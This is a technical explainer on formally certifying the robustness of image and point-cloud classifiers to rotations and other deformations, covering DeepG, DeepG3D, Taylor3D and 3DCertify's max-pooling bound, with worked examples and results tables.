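The violation at an angle θ is the height of the line minus the brightness, here 1.07 − 0.90θ − p(θ). DeepG needs an upper limit on the violation over the whole piece. More samples would not provide one, for the same reason that testing many angles doesn't prove a network robust. What makes a proof possible is a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how fast a function can change as its input moves. If the violation never changes faster than L, then on an interval of width h

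```
largest violation  ≤  violation at the center  +  L · h/2
```

A single evaluation thus covers an interval of angles. For example, with L = 2, one evaluation in the middle of the range from 0 to π/4 leaves an uncertainty of 0.79, which is too large to be useful for a pixel value between 0 and 1. Splitting the range into forty equal intervals and evaluating at the middle of each brings the uncertainty below 0.02.

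DeepG searches the range of angles using branch and bound. It keeps a list of intervals, each with an upper limit on the violation there, and records the largest violation found so far. At each step it splits the interval with the highest limit. It drops an interval once its limit is no more than a tolerance ε above the largest violation found, because no violation in that interval can exceed the recorded one by more than ε. The search ends when no intervals are left, and the largest violation found is then within ε of the true maximum. Most of the work goes into the angles where the line is worst.

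DeepG computes the Lipschitz constant with interval arithmetic. It runs the chain rule backward through the transformation, as in training a network, but with an interval in place of each number. This gives a range that contains every slope the function can have on the interval. The slope doesn't exist at the kinks, but Batten and colleagues proved that the steepest slope among the points where it does exist is enough. They compute the slopes separately in each cell that the point may pass through and keep the widest range.

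Interval arithmetic works here, although it did badly on the pixel values, because a loose L only makes the search slower. If L is twice as large as necessary, the search has to cut the intervals about twice as finely, but the final answer is still within ε of the true maximum. When interval arithmetic bounds the pixel value directly, all the looseness ends up in the bound.

The slopes also save work when there are several parameters. If the violation only increases with one of them, its maximum lies at the upper end of that parameter's range, and DeepG can fix the parameter there. When DeepG splits a box in two, it takes into account both the function's steepness and the box's length in each direction.

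### Step 3: lowering the line

For the example pixel, Balunović and colleagues ran the search with ε = 0.02 and found a violation of 0.08. The true maximum is thus at most 0.10, and lowering the line by that much makes it sound:

```
1.07 − 0.08 − 0.02 − 0.90θ   =   0.97 − 0.90θ   ≤   p(θ)     for every θ from 0 to π/4
```

A constant lower bound for this pixel can be at most 0.44, the brightness at θ = 0.7. The line is tighter at θ = 0.1, where it gives 0.88 and the true value is 0.98. It loses this advantage near the other end of the range. At θ = 0.7 it gives 0.34, and a good constant might do as well.

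The third step would make any line sound, so an unlucky choice of samples can loosen the bound but can't make it unsound. In principle, DeepG could skip the first step and leave everything to the correction, but Cohen and colleagues found that fitting the line first makes the bounds significantly more precise.

DeepG repeats the three steps for the upper line, and it computes both lines for every pixel and every piece of the range. Batten and colleagues report that the MNIST experiment with rotations of ±30° used ten pieces. A 784-pixel image therefore requires 15,680 linear programs and the same number of searches. They don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel.

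A reviewer of the paper by Balunović and colleagues thought this seemed to require a great deal of computation. The reviewer proposed stopping the search early, accepting a looser line, and using the time saved to cut the range into more pieces whenever the proof fails. For the example pixel, the reviewer suggested a cut at π/8, or about 0.393, which is almost exactly where the kink is, so the curve would be nearly smooth on each side. Balunović and colleagues replied that every additional piece needs another run of the verifier, which is slower than computing the bounds. This is true of large networks. On two residual networks with several hundred thousand neurons, computing the bounds took 25 seconds on average and the verifier took at least 528. The reviewer's idea has held up better on small networks, where Cohen and colleagues later found that narrower pieces raise the certified rate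 more than a finer search does.

### What the optimality theorem covers

Balunović and colleagues prove that DeepG's bounds approach the best possible ones as the number of samples grows. Let G be the average gap between the pixel's value and DeepG's lower line, and let G* be the same average for the best sound line. For every δ > 0 there is a number of samples beyond which, with high probability,

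```
|G − G*|  <  δ + ε
```

The same holds for the upper line. The bounds are sound for any choice of samples, so the probability applies only to how tight they are. The theorem does not specify how many samples a given δ requires.

It compares DeepG with the best single line, which can still be far from the curve. The example pixel has brightness 0.98 at θ = 0.1 and 0.44 at θ = 0.7. A line that stays below both values can be no higher than their average, 0.71, at the halfway point θ = 0.4, where the true brightness is 0.92. This leaves a gap of at least 0.21 however many samples DeepG takes. Using several lines at once would not help, because the same limit applies to each, so closing the gap requires a narrower range of angles.

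Minimizing volume is also only a proxy for the verifier's goal, which is to prove a positive lower bound on the margin. The margin may be sensitive to a few pixels at a few angles, but the volume objective weights all angles equally and treats each pixel separately, so a gap in an empty corner of the image counts as much as a gap in the middle of the digit. A pair of lines with more area between them could sometimes certify an image on which the minimum-area pair fails.

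There is exactly one rotated image at any one angle, but the enclosure lets each pixel lie anywhere between its two lines at that angle, independently of its neighbors. The shared θ removes most of the freedom that a plain box would allow, and the rest amounts to slight pixel noise. Balunović and colleagues make the same observation, which is why they trained their networks to resist pixel noise as well as transformations.

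Even the tightest convex enclosure contains mixtures of the rotated images. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that some of these mixtures can look like a different class when the range of rotations is wide. In that case, no choice of linear bounds can certify the whole range in a single pass. This is one reason DeepG starts by splitting the range into pieces.

In practice the bounds get close to their limit quickly. Balunović and colleagues tested this on rotations of up to 2° either way combined with scaling of up to 5%, using different numbers of samples and different tolerances:

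| Samples | Tolerance ε | Average distance between the lines | Certified | Time for the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 54.8% | 1.1 s |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 96.5% | 1.2 s |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 97.8% | 4.9 s |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 98.2% | 46.1 s |

The largest improvement comes from lowering the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01. With 100 samples in both cases, this raises the certified rate by more than 40 percentage points and takes a tenth of a second longer. After that, using a hundred times as many samples and a far smaller tolerance adds less than two points. The distance between the lines levels off at about 0.005, presumably because a straight line cannot follow the curve any more closely. Even 100 samples may be more than necessary, since Cohen and colleagues saw no major improvement beyond ten for rotated digits.

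### What DeepG could certify in 2019

Balunović and colleagues compared DeepG with intervals on three collections of small images. Both methods used the same pieces of the range, roughly the same computing time and the same verifier, DeepPoly. The networks had three or four layers and were trained with transformed images and pixel noise. The table shows some of the results as shares of the correctly classified images. "Errors found" is the share for which at least one of 100 random transformations produced a wrong label. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

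| Images and transformation | Errors found | Intervals | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, shift ±2 pixels in each direction | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST, scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling ±20% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 54.2% |

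Intervals did worst when more than one parameter varied, never certifying more than 3.5% of images in the paper's seven such tests. DeepG did much better, but its results also worsened as the number of parameters grew. With four parameters (third row), it certified about a third of the digits. Random testing found no errors on the other two thirds, so those images had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

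The comparison with the Polyhedra baseline is more useful for understanding why DeepG works, because both methods use linear bounds and differ only in that the baseline bounds each operation separately while DeepG bounds them all at once. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, the baseline certified 14% of images and DeepG 90%. For scaling by up to 4% the rates were 23% and 75%, and for shearing by up to 10% they were 12% and 38%. Intervals certified no images in any of the three tests. Keeping track of θ therefore explains only part of DeepG's advantage over intervals, and on these transformations it seems to explain less than bounding the operations together does.

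The pixel bounds did not cause all of the failures in 2019. Batten and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with linear bounds of the same kind, but replaced DeepPoly with VENUS, a slower verifier that treats ReLUs exactly, and added the constraint that brightness must stay within its permitted range. The certified rate rose from 87.8% to 90.8% for the rotated digits and from 54.2% to 65.0% for the rotated and sheared photographs. Because VENUS is exact, a failure that isn't a timeout means that the enclosure contains an image that the network misclassifies. For the digits, this image can't be a rotation of the original, since proofs on narrower pieces later showed that the network classifies all of those rotations correctly.

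## Bounding a transformed point cloud: DeepG3D and Taylor3D

DeepG must sample and search because blending pixels makes brightness an irregular function of θ, whereas the coordinates of a rotated point vary smoothly with θ. 3DCertify, by Lorenz and colleagues, was the first verifier to prove that point cloud networks withstand rotations and similar deformations, and it has two methods for finding linear bounds on the coordinates. DeepG3D extends DeepG's sampling and search to three dimensions. Taylor3D uses Taylor's formula from calculus instead and is far faster. Both pass their bounds to an existing verifier, usually DeepPoly, to which Lorenz and colleagues added a tighter bound for max pooling.

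### Rotation, shear, twist and taper

A transformation moves every point of the cloud by the same formula with the same θ. With the z-axis pointing up, a point (x, y, z) goes to:

```
rotation about z:   ( x cos θ − y sin θ,        x sin θ + y cos θ,        z )
shear:              ( x + θ₁z,                  y + θ₂z,                  z )
twist:              ( x cos(θz) − y sin(θz),    x sin(θz) + y cos(θz),    z )
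taper:              ( (1 + θ₂z + ½θ₁²z) x,      (1 + θ₂z + ½θ₁²z) y,      z )
```

Shear slides each horizontal slice of the object sideways in proportion to its height. Twist turns each slice by an angle proportional to its height, so the top and bottom turn in opposite directions. Taper widens the object toward one end and narrows it toward the other. Rotations about the x- and y-axes use the rotation formula with the coordinates exchanged.

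Before classification, a standard step centers each object and scales it to fit inside a sphere of radius 1. This undoes any shift or change of size, so Lorenz and colleagues do not certify those. It also keeps z between −1 and 1, and the twist parameter is the angle by which a slice at height 1 turns. Their paper gives twists of "10" and "20" without a unit. Chu, Li and Li (2022) read these numbers as degrees in *TPC*, a later paper on certifying the same transformations. They must be degrees, because 20 radians would turn the top of the object more than three times around.

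Transformations can also follow one another. Rotating an object about the vertical axis, tapering it and then twisting it takes four parameters: one for the rotation, two for the taper and one for the twist.

### DeepG3D: the same search with new derivatives

DeepG3D bounds each coordinate the way DeepG bounds a pixel, with the same sampling, linear program and Lipschitz correction. Lorenz and colleagues reuse this procedure unchanged, so DeepG's optimality theorem also applies to DeepG3D.

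They had to replace the derivatives, from which the search gets its Lipschitz constants. For images, the derivatives include the slope of the interpolation formula. For points there is no interpolation, so only the derivatives of the transformation remain. A rotation about the vertical axis has this derivative with respect to θ:

```
( −x sin θ − y cos θ,    x cos θ − y sin θ,    0 )
```

The third entry is 0 because a point's height does not depend on the angle. The paper's appendix has z there, which is evidently a misprint, since the paper's Taylor formula for the same rotation has 0 in that position.

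DeepG3D also needs the derivatives of each transformation with respect to the point itself, so that it can handle combined transformations. If the program rotates an object and then tapers it, a small change in the angle moves the point, and the taper then stretches that movement. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of the two steps. A Jacobian is a table of all the derivatives of a function with several inputs and outputs, and the appendix lists the Jacobians for every transformation.

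Points are easier to search over than pixels. Their coordinates are differentiable at every θ, so kinks need no special treatment. The derivatives are also small, because a point at distance ρ from the axis moves by ρ per radian of rotation, and ρ is at most 1 after scaling. There are also fewer coordinates than pixels to bound. Rotating a 64-point cloud about the vertical axis changes 128 coordinates, while even an MNIST digit has 784 pixels.

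### Why each extra parameter makes the search longer

If a coordinate changes by at most 1 per radian, an interval of width h leaves an uncertainty of h/2. Covering a range of 2° (0.035 radians) with a tolerance of 0.0001 then takes 175 equal intervals. Dividing two parameters this finely produces 30,625 boxes, and dividing four produces more than 900 million. DeepG3D needs far fewer because it drops every box that cannot contain the largest violation, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the worst case.

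On a 64-point cloud, DeepG3D's measured time is about 0.2 seconds for a twist, which has one parameter, and 0.4 seconds for a rotation about all three axes. Rotation, taper and twist together have four parameters and take between 32 and 65 seconds, so the fourth parameter adds much more time than the second and third.

DeepG is slow partly because of how Balunović and colleagues programmed it. In Super-DeepG, Cohen and colleagues replaced the step-by-step search with an equal division of the range, like the 175 intervals above, and evaluated all the intervals and pixels at once on a graphics processor. For digits rotated by up to 30° and certified in 1° pieces, the time per image fell from 211 seconds to 0.4, though some of that speed-up is due to hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. Super-DeepG handles only images. The same approach should work for point coordinates, but the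 number of boxes in an equal division grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

### Taylor3D: a tangent plus a bound on its error

Taylor3D avoids the search by starting from the tangent. Let f(θ) be one coordinate of a transformed point and t the midpoint of the range. Taylor's theorem states that

```
f(θ)  =  f(t) + (θ − t) f′(t) + R(θ)

R(θ)  =  ½ (θ − t)² f″(ξ)      for some ξ between t and θ
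```

The terms before R(θ) describe the tangent to the curve at the midpoint, which is a straight line. The remainder R(θ) is the distance between the curve and this tangent. The theorem guarantees that a suitable ξ exists but gives no way to find it. Lorenz and colleagues therefore let ξ be anything in the range and evaluate the formula for R with interval arithmetic, which gives constants L_R and U_R with L_R ≤ R(θ) ≤ U_R. Adding them to the tangent gives the bounds:

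```
f(t) + (θ − t) f′(t) + L_R   ≤   f(θ)   ≤   f(t) + (θ − t) f′(t) + U_R
```

The two bounds are parallel lines. They are sound by construction, so they need no samples, linear program or correction. Interval arithmetic was too loose for bounding whole coordinates, but here it bounds only the remainder, which is small when the range is narrow.

With several parameters the tangent line becomes a tangent plane (or hyperplane), and the remainder has one term for every pair of parameters:

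```
R(θ)  =  ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ (θᵢ − tᵢ)(θⱼ − tⱼ) · ∂²f/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ (ξ)
```

Lorenz and colleagues describe Taylor3D as taking constant time, meaning that the number of operations does not depend on how wide the range is or how strongly the function curves. The number still varies with the transformation, because k parameters give k² terms and combining transformations makes the derivatives longer. Taylor3D takes 0.07 milliseconds for a shear and about 65 milliseconds for the four-parameter combination.

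Taylor3D works for any transformation with continuous second derivatives. Applying two such transformations in sequence gives another one, so Taylor3D also covers combinations. It does not carry over directly to images, because the brightness of a rotated pixel has kinks, where even the first derivative does not exist. DeepG only needs a limit on how fast the brightness changes, and such a limit exists despite the kinks.

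### One coordinate at ±90° and at ±1°

Lorenz and colleagues illustrate the method with the point (1, 1, 1), rotated about the vertical axis by up to 90° either way. Its new x-coordinate is cos θ − sin θ. At the midpoint, θ = 0, this equals 1 and has slope −1, so the tangent is 1 − θ. The second derivative is −cos θ + sin θ. Over this range the cosine lies in [0, 1], the sine in [−1, 1], and θ² in [0, π²/4], or about [0, 2.47]. Interval arithmetic gives

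```
R  ∈  ½ · ( −[0, 1] + [−1, 1] ) · [0, 2.47]
   =  ½ · [−2, 1] · [0, 2.47]
   =  [−2.47, 1.23]
```

The upper line is therefore 2.23 − θ and the lower line is −1.47 − θ, 3.70 apart. The coordinate itself varies only between −1 and 1.41, a range of 2.41. Even interval arithmetic, the crudest method, does better here when applied directly to cos θ − sin θ, giving [−1, 2], which has width 3.

Much of the excess comes from the interval step. The true remainder, cos θ − sin θ − 1 + θ, ranges from −1.57 to 0. The computed lower limit is too low because it combines a cosine of 1 with a sine of −1, which cannot occur at the same ξ. The computed upper limit is positive, although the curve never rises above its tangent in this range.

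The rest comes from making the two lines parallel. Under DeepG's midpoint rule, the best upper line is the tangent, 1 − θ, with no correction. The best lower line joins the two ends of the curve and is about −0.64θ. The average distance between them is 1.00, so Taylor3D's bounds are almost four times as far apart as they need to be. DeepG3D could get close to these lines with enough samples.

For narrow ranges the picture is entirely different. Between −1° and 1°, the cosine stays above 0.9998, the sine stays within 0.0175 of zero, and θ² is at most 0.0003. The same calculation puts R in [−0.000155, 0]. This table compares the distance between Taylor3D's lines with the best possible average distance:

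| Range of θ | Variation of the coordinate | Taylor3D | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±90° | 2.41 | 3.70 | 1.00 |
| ±10° | 0.347 | 0.0179 | 0.0152 |
| ±1° | 0.035 | 0.000155 | 0.000152 |

At ±1°, Taylor3D is within 2% of the best possible result. Its lines get closer together quickly because the remainder contains (θ − t)², so halving the range divides the distance between them by at least four. Going from ±90° to ±1° divides θ² by 8,100. The interval for the second derivative narrows from [−2, 1] to about [−1.02, −0.98], which reduces the distance by a further factor of three. The gap between constant bounds shrinks only in proportion to the range, because they must cover the full variation of the coordinate. At ±1°, they are more than 200 times as far apart as Taylor3D's lines.

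### Where the bounds are exact

The coordinate x + θ₁z is linear in θ₁, so its second derivatives are zero and shear has no remainder. The upper and lower planes therefore coincide, and the enclosure contains exactly the sheared versions of the object. If certification fails for a shear, either the network makes an error on one of those versions or the bounds on its layers are too loose.

For taper, the second derivative with respect to θ₁ is the constant zx and all other second derivatives are zero, so interval arithmetic finds the exact range of the remainder. One plane touches the surface along the middle of θ₁'s range and the other at both ends, so no sound planes could be closer together on average. Taylor3D therefore immediately finds the bounds that DeepG3D approaches by sampling.

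A twist rotates each point by an angle proportional to its height z. Its second derivative therefore has an extra factor of z² compared with a rotation's, so the bounds for a point halfway up are four times as tight as those for a point at the top, at the same distance from the axis.

The bounds get looser with more parameters because interval arithmetic bounds each term of the remainder separately. A squared term such as (θ₁ − t₁)² cannot be negative, but a product such as (θ₁ − t₁)(θ₂ − t₂) can have either sign and appears twice in the sum. If all the second derivatives had the same constant value, the planes for three parameters would be 15 times as far apart as the lines for one. At ±1° per axis, the gap between the planes would still be only about 0.002 for an object of radius 1.

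### Rotating objects about one, two and three axes

Lorenz and colleagues tested both methods on ModelNet40, a collection of objects in 40 classes such as tables and airplanes. The classifier was PointNet, which processes each point separately and then combines the results by max pooling. They used 100 random objects from the test set, with 64 points per object. For the rotations below, they split the range into 2° pieces along each axis and certified every piece with DeepPoly. The certification rates are percentages of the correctly classified objects.

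| Method | Z, ±20° | Z, ±60° | Z and X, ±5° | Z and X, ±10° | All three, ±2° | All three, ±5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 70.7% | 54.3% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Implicit splitting | 84.8% | 80.4% | 10.9% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| DeepG3D | 96.7% | 95.7% | 89.1% | 73.9% | 72.8% | 58.7% |
| Taylor3D | 96.7% | 95.7% | 89.1% | 73.9% | 69.6% | 58.7% |

Implicit splitting comes from Mohapatra and colleagues, and Lorenz and colleagues extended it to three dimensions with 15,625 pieces. It helps noticeably for rotations about one axis but hardly at all for two or three, probably because all the pieces share one set of linear bounds on the activation functions, and those bounds must hold for every rotation at once.

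DeepG3D and Taylor3D agree in five of the six columns. This is expected from the worked example, because a 2° piece spans ±1° around its midpoint, where Taylor3D's lines are almost the best possible. They differ only for three axes at ±2°, where the remainder has the most terms and Taylor3D certifies three fewer objects.

All the percentages fit 92 correctly classified objects out of 100, so each object counts for about 1.1 percentage points. The 95.7% at ±60°, a range that covers a third of all orientations about the vertical axis, is then 88 of the 100 objects. Chu and colleagues convert the same result into a share of all inputs and get 81.0%. They appear to have multiplied 95.7% by an accuracy of about 85%, which is lower than the 92% on these 100 objects and may be the network's accuracy on a larger set.

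Small rotations about three axes can combine into a larger one. Chu and colleagues prove that rotations of up to θ about each axis amount to a single rotation of at most 2θ about some tilted axis. For ±5° per axis, this limit is 10°, and the largest rotation that occurs is about 8.8°.

It is hard to tell how many of the uncertified objects the network misclassifies at some angle. Lorenz and colleagues cite an attack by other researchers that succeeded on 95% of objects with three-axis rotations of at most 2.81°, and conclude that no method could certify the attacked network for much larger angles. Their own network must be considerably more robust, since they proved 58.7% of objects safe at ±5°. The remaining 41.3% have not been proved safe, but the network has no known errors on them.

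### Other deformations and combinations

The next table covers three-axis rotation again, the other deformations and several combinations, this time apparently without splitting. The times include computing the bounds on the coordinates but not running the verifier.

| Transformation | Range (±) | Taylor3D | DeepG3D | Taylor3D time | DeepG3D time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, three axes | 1° | 73.9% | 73.9% | 8.87 ms | 391 ms |
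| | 1.5° | 8.7% | 8.7% | 6.88 ms | 405 ms |
| Shear | 0.02 | 93.5% | 93.5% | 0.07 ms | 230 ms |
| | 0.03 | 70.7% | 70.7% | 0.07 ms | 228 ms |
| Taper | 0.1 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 0.46 ms | 232 ms |
| | 0.2 | 28.3% | 28.3% | 0.47 ms | 232 ms |
| Twist | 10° | 76.1% | 76.1% | 0.70 ms | 209 ms |
| | 20° | 23.9% | 23.9% | 0.64 ms | 211 ms |
| Rotation about z, then twist | 1°, 10° | 57.6% | 60.9% | 3.04 ms | 580 ms |
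| | 1°, 20° | 7.6% | 16.3% | 3.21 ms | 515 ms |
| Rotation about z, then taper | 1°, 0.1 | 69.6% | 68.5% | 4.64 ms | 531 ms |
| | 1°, 0.2 | 20.7% | 20.7% | 4.54 ms | 918 ms |
| Rotation about z, taper, twist | 1°, 0.1, 10° | 20.7% | 20.7% | 64 ms | 32,216 ms |
| | 1°, 0.2, 20° | 5.4% | 5.4% | 65 ms | 65,447 ms |

The certified rate for shear drops from 93.5% to 70.7% when the range grows from 0.02 to 0.03. The bounds on the coordinates are exact in both cases, so better bounds on the transformation could not have prevented this drop. Similarly, the certified rate for taper falls to 28.3% at ±0.2, although the two planes are at most 0.01 apart for any coordinate and no other pair of planes would be closer on average.

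For three-axis rotation, a large part of such losses comes from loose bounds. Without splitting the range, both methods certify only 8.7% of the objects at ±1.5°. When the range is split into 2° pieces, they certify 58.7% at ±5°, which includes every rotation in the ±1.5° range. If the network is the same in both experiments, at least half of the objects are provably robust at ±1.5°, but the verifier doesn't certify them when it covers that range in a single pass.

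DeepG3D has its clearest advantage on the combination of a 1° rotation and a 20° twist, where it certifies 15 objects and Taylor3D certifies 7. Both transformations turn a point about the same axis, so together they turn it by ψ + θz, where ψ is the rotation angle and θ the twist. The true remainder depends on the square of this sum, which cannot be negative. Taylor3D bounds ψ², θ²z² and 2ψθz separately, so its bounds include cases where the last term is negative while the squares are zero. This makes the bounds about a tenth looser at the top of the object. A combination also has longer formulas for its second derivatives, and interval arithmetic adds some looseness at each step of evaluating them. DeepG3D avoids both problems because it works with the combined function as a whole.

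Taylor3D certifies more objects than DeepG3D in one case, rotation and taper, with 69.6% against 68.5%, a difference of one object. DeepG3D reaches the best planes only in the limit, so with a finite number of samples and a nonzero tolerance, its planes can be slightly worse than the tangent. Also, the planes with the smallest volume between them do not always give the largest lower bound on the margin.

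### How much time Taylor3D saves

In these experiments, Taylor3D's speedup over DeepG3D ranges from 44 times for three-axis rotation to about 3,300 times for shear, where DeepG3D runs its full search even though the function is already linear.

The gain is larger still for big point clouds. Lorenz and colleagues timed both methods on real laser scans of up to 300,000 points:

| Points | Rotation: Taylor3D | Rotation: DeepG3D | Twist: Taylor3D | Twist: DeepG3D |
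|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.036 s | 393 s | 0.070 s | 366 s |
| 200,000 | 0.070 s | 887 s | 0.169 s | 848 s |
| 300,000 | 0.104 s | 1,502 s | 0.266 s | 1,496 s |

For the largest scan, Taylor3D bounded a rotation in a tenth of a second, while DeepG3D took 25 minutes. Taylor3D was about 14,400 times faster for rotation and 5,600 times faster for twist, even though it used one processor thread and DeepG3D used 16. Since both methods handle each point separately, their times grow roughly in proportion to the number of points.

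Lorenz and colleagues suggest that Taylor3D could serve applications that need an immediate answer, but computing bounds on the coordinates is only the first step of certification. For a 64-point cloud rotated by up to 3° about one axis, the verifier took between 56 and 119 seconds, depending on a setting of the pooling bound. DeepG3D needs only a fifth of a second for a one-parameter transformation, so replacing it with Taylor3D saves little of the total time. Taylor3D saves a substantial share when there are four parameters, where DeepG3D takes about as long as the verifier, or when the cloud is very large. The timings on laser scans cover only the bounds on the coordinates. The largest clouds that Lorenz and colleagues carried through a whole network had 2,048 points, and in that test each point moved independently by a small amount instead of rotating with the others.

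### Labeling the parts of an object

A network can also perform part segmentation, which means labeling every point of an object with the part it belongs to, such as the wing of an airplane or the leg of a chair. Each point has its own label and margins, so the verifier tries to prove for each point separately that its label stays correct for every θ in the range.

The network for this task is a variant of PointNet. It computes features for each point, pools them into one description of the whole object, and attaches a copy of this description to every point's features before predicting the labels. DeepPoly could not handle this design, so Lorenz and colleagues wrote rules for copying and joining lists of features. These operations only copy and rearrange values, so they need no relaxation. The difficulty is that a layer may now receive inputs from several earlier layers, and back-substitution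 has to follow all of them.

They trained the network on 64-point objects from ShapeNet-Part, a collection of objects with labeled parts, and certified rotations about the vertical axis in 5° pieces. The rates are shares of the correctly labeled points:

| Method | Rotation up to ±5° | Rotation up to ±10° |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 44.1% | 32.2% |
| Implicit splitting | 50.5% | 46.5% |
| DeepG3D | 96.6% | 95.7% |
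| Taylor3D | 96.5% | 95.6% |

DeepG3D and Taylor3D again give nearly the same result, and both certify at least about twice as many points as the baselines. With 64 points per object, a rate of 96.6% leaves about two points per object uncertified on average. These may be spread over many objects, so the share of objects with every point certified may be lower than 96.6%. The certified rate hardly changes for larger clouds. With 1,024 points per object, Lorenz and colleagues certified 95.5% of the points for rotations of up to 5° either way.

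## Max pooling and learned alignment in point cloud networks

Over narrow ranges, DeepG3D and Taylor3D enclose the moving points almost perfectly, so most of the remaining looseness comes from the network. Two components of PointNet are particularly difficult to handle: the maximum taken over all points of the object, and the T-Nets, a pair of small networks that learn to bring the object into a standard pose. 3DCertify uses its own bound for the maximum and omits the T-Nets.

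### One small network for every point

A point cloud has no order, so a classifier should give the same answer whichever point comes first in the file. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, considered sorting the points, but no ordering of points in space stays stable when the points move a little. Networks that read the points as a sequence have trouble with thousands of them. Qi and colleagues therefore combined the points with a function that ignores order, the maximum. PointNet works in three steps:

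1. A small network φ turns the coordinates of one point into a list of features. Every point goes through the same network with the same weights.
2. For each feature, PointNet keeps only the largest value over all points (max pooling).
3. An ordinary classifier ρ turns the list of maxima into class scores.

*Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), a survey of networks that take sets as input, puts this in one formula:

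```
scores  =  ρ( max φ(p) )      with the maximum over all points p, feature by feature
```

In the version that Lorenz and colleagues certify, φ has five layers and outputs 1,024 features per point, and ρ has three layers. For a 64-point cloud, the pooling layer reduces 65,536 numbers to 1,024, each the maximum of 64 inputs. For a 1,024-point cloud, each is the maximum of 1,024 inputs, whereas image classifiers often pool over just four neighboring values.

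Each maximum comes from a single point, which Qi and colleagues call a critical point. In their pictures, the critical points roughly trace the skeleton of the object. Removing the other points doesn't change the output, which makes PointNet robust to missing data. This robustness doesn't extend to rotation, because a rotation moves the critical points too and can change which point supplies which maximum.

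### A constant upper bound discards the angle

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the values of one feature at the n points, with limits lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ, and let y be their maximum. A lower bound is easy to find. Since y is at least as large as every input, any xᵢ will do, and DeepPoly takes the one with the highest lᵢ. The upper bound is harder because no single input is sure to exceed all the others. DeepPoly uses the highest of the upper limits, which is a constant:

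```
xⱼ  ≤  y  ≤  max uᵢ        where j is the input with the highest lower limit
```

The upper bound is sound, but it no longer depends on θ. During back-substitution, every term that receives this bound becomes a constant, so it cannot cancel against terms that still vary with θ. CNN-Cert, a verifier for image networks, has a max pooling bound that does depend on the inputs, but it was much looser on PointNet.

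### One plane from the convex hull

3DCertify first checks whether one input is always larger than the rest. For example, if x₁ lies in [−1, −0.1] and x₂ in [0, 1], the maximum is always x₂, so no relaxation is needed.

If x₁ can instead reach 0.25, either input may win. One option would be to certify the two cases separately, but the number of cases grows far too quickly with more inputs and layers. Lorenz and colleagues compute the convex hull of both cases, the smallest convex shape that contains them. In this example it has two sloping planes on top:

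```
y  ≤  0.25 + 0.75x₂
y  ≤  0.2 + 0.2x₁ + x₂
```

The maximum is a convex function, so a plane that is high enough at the four corners of the box is high enough everywhere. This table compares the two planes with DeepPoly's constant:

| x₁ | x₂ | True maximum | DeepPoly | 0.25 + 0.75x₂ | 0.2 + 0.2x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
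| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

Keeping both planes would slow down back-substitution, so 3DCertify keeps the one with the lower peak. That is 0.25 + 0.75x₂, which peaks at 1, while the other plane reaches 1.25. (Averaged over the box, the two are equally high, at 0.625.)

The new bound has the same maximum as the constant it replaces, so it doesn't narrow the interval for y, but it helps in later layers. Suppose a later neuron computes y − x₂. DeepPoly's constant gives an upper bound of 1 − x₂, which can be as large as 1. The plane gives 0.25 − 0.25x₂, which is at most 0.25, the true maximum.

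The time to compute a convex hull grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so 3DCertify divides the inputs into small groups. For 16 inputs, it bounds the maximum of the first eight and the maximum of the last eight, then bounds the larger of the two results. With groups of eight, a 64-point cloud takes two rounds and a 1,024-point cloud takes four. Each round adds another relaxation, which should reduce precision somewhat.

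The 3DCertify paper lists a provably more precise bound among its contributions, but its method section says that greater precision cannot always be proved. This is because a plane can be below DeepPoly's constant at some corners and above it at others, as with the plane that 3DCertify rejected in the example. The case for the new bound therefore depends on experiments.

### From 16 points to 1,024

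Lorenz and colleagues trained a separate PointNet for each of seven cloud sizes and certified rotations of up to ±3° about the vertical axis, without splitting the range. All runs used Taylor3D to bound the coordinates and differed only in the bound for max pooling. Each rate is the share of correctly classified objects that were certified.

| Points | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
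| CNN-Cert's bound | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.3% | 2.2% | 4.4% | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| DeepPoly's bound | 95.1% | 94.0% | 91.3% | 72.2% | 51.1% | 39.3% | 28.1% |
| 3DCertify's bound | 97.5% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 81.1% | 66.7% | 49.4% | 37.1% |

The new bound makes little difference for clouds of up to 64 points. Its largest gain is 15.6 percentage points, for clouds of 256 points. But even with the new bound, the certified rate falls by 60 percentage points between the smallest clouds and the largest. Some of this drop could be due to differences between the networks, since each cloud size has its own network, but it seems unlikely that a PointNet becomes so much more sensitive to a 3° rotation when the object is sampled in more detail.

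The part segmentation network handles large clouds much better than the classifier, since its certified rate is nearly the same at 1,024 points as at 64. It pools only 128 features, and each point's own features bypass the pooling layer, whereas everything in the classifier passes through it.

For 64 points, the certified rate was 93.5% with groups of 4, 8 and 12 inputs, which took 56, 76 and 119 seconds per object. Larger groups took more than three hours. In theory, a single hull over all 64 inputs would be the most precise, but there is no evidence here that grouping reduces precision at this size. Lorenz and colleagues did not repeat the test on larger clouds, where grouping takes more rounds.

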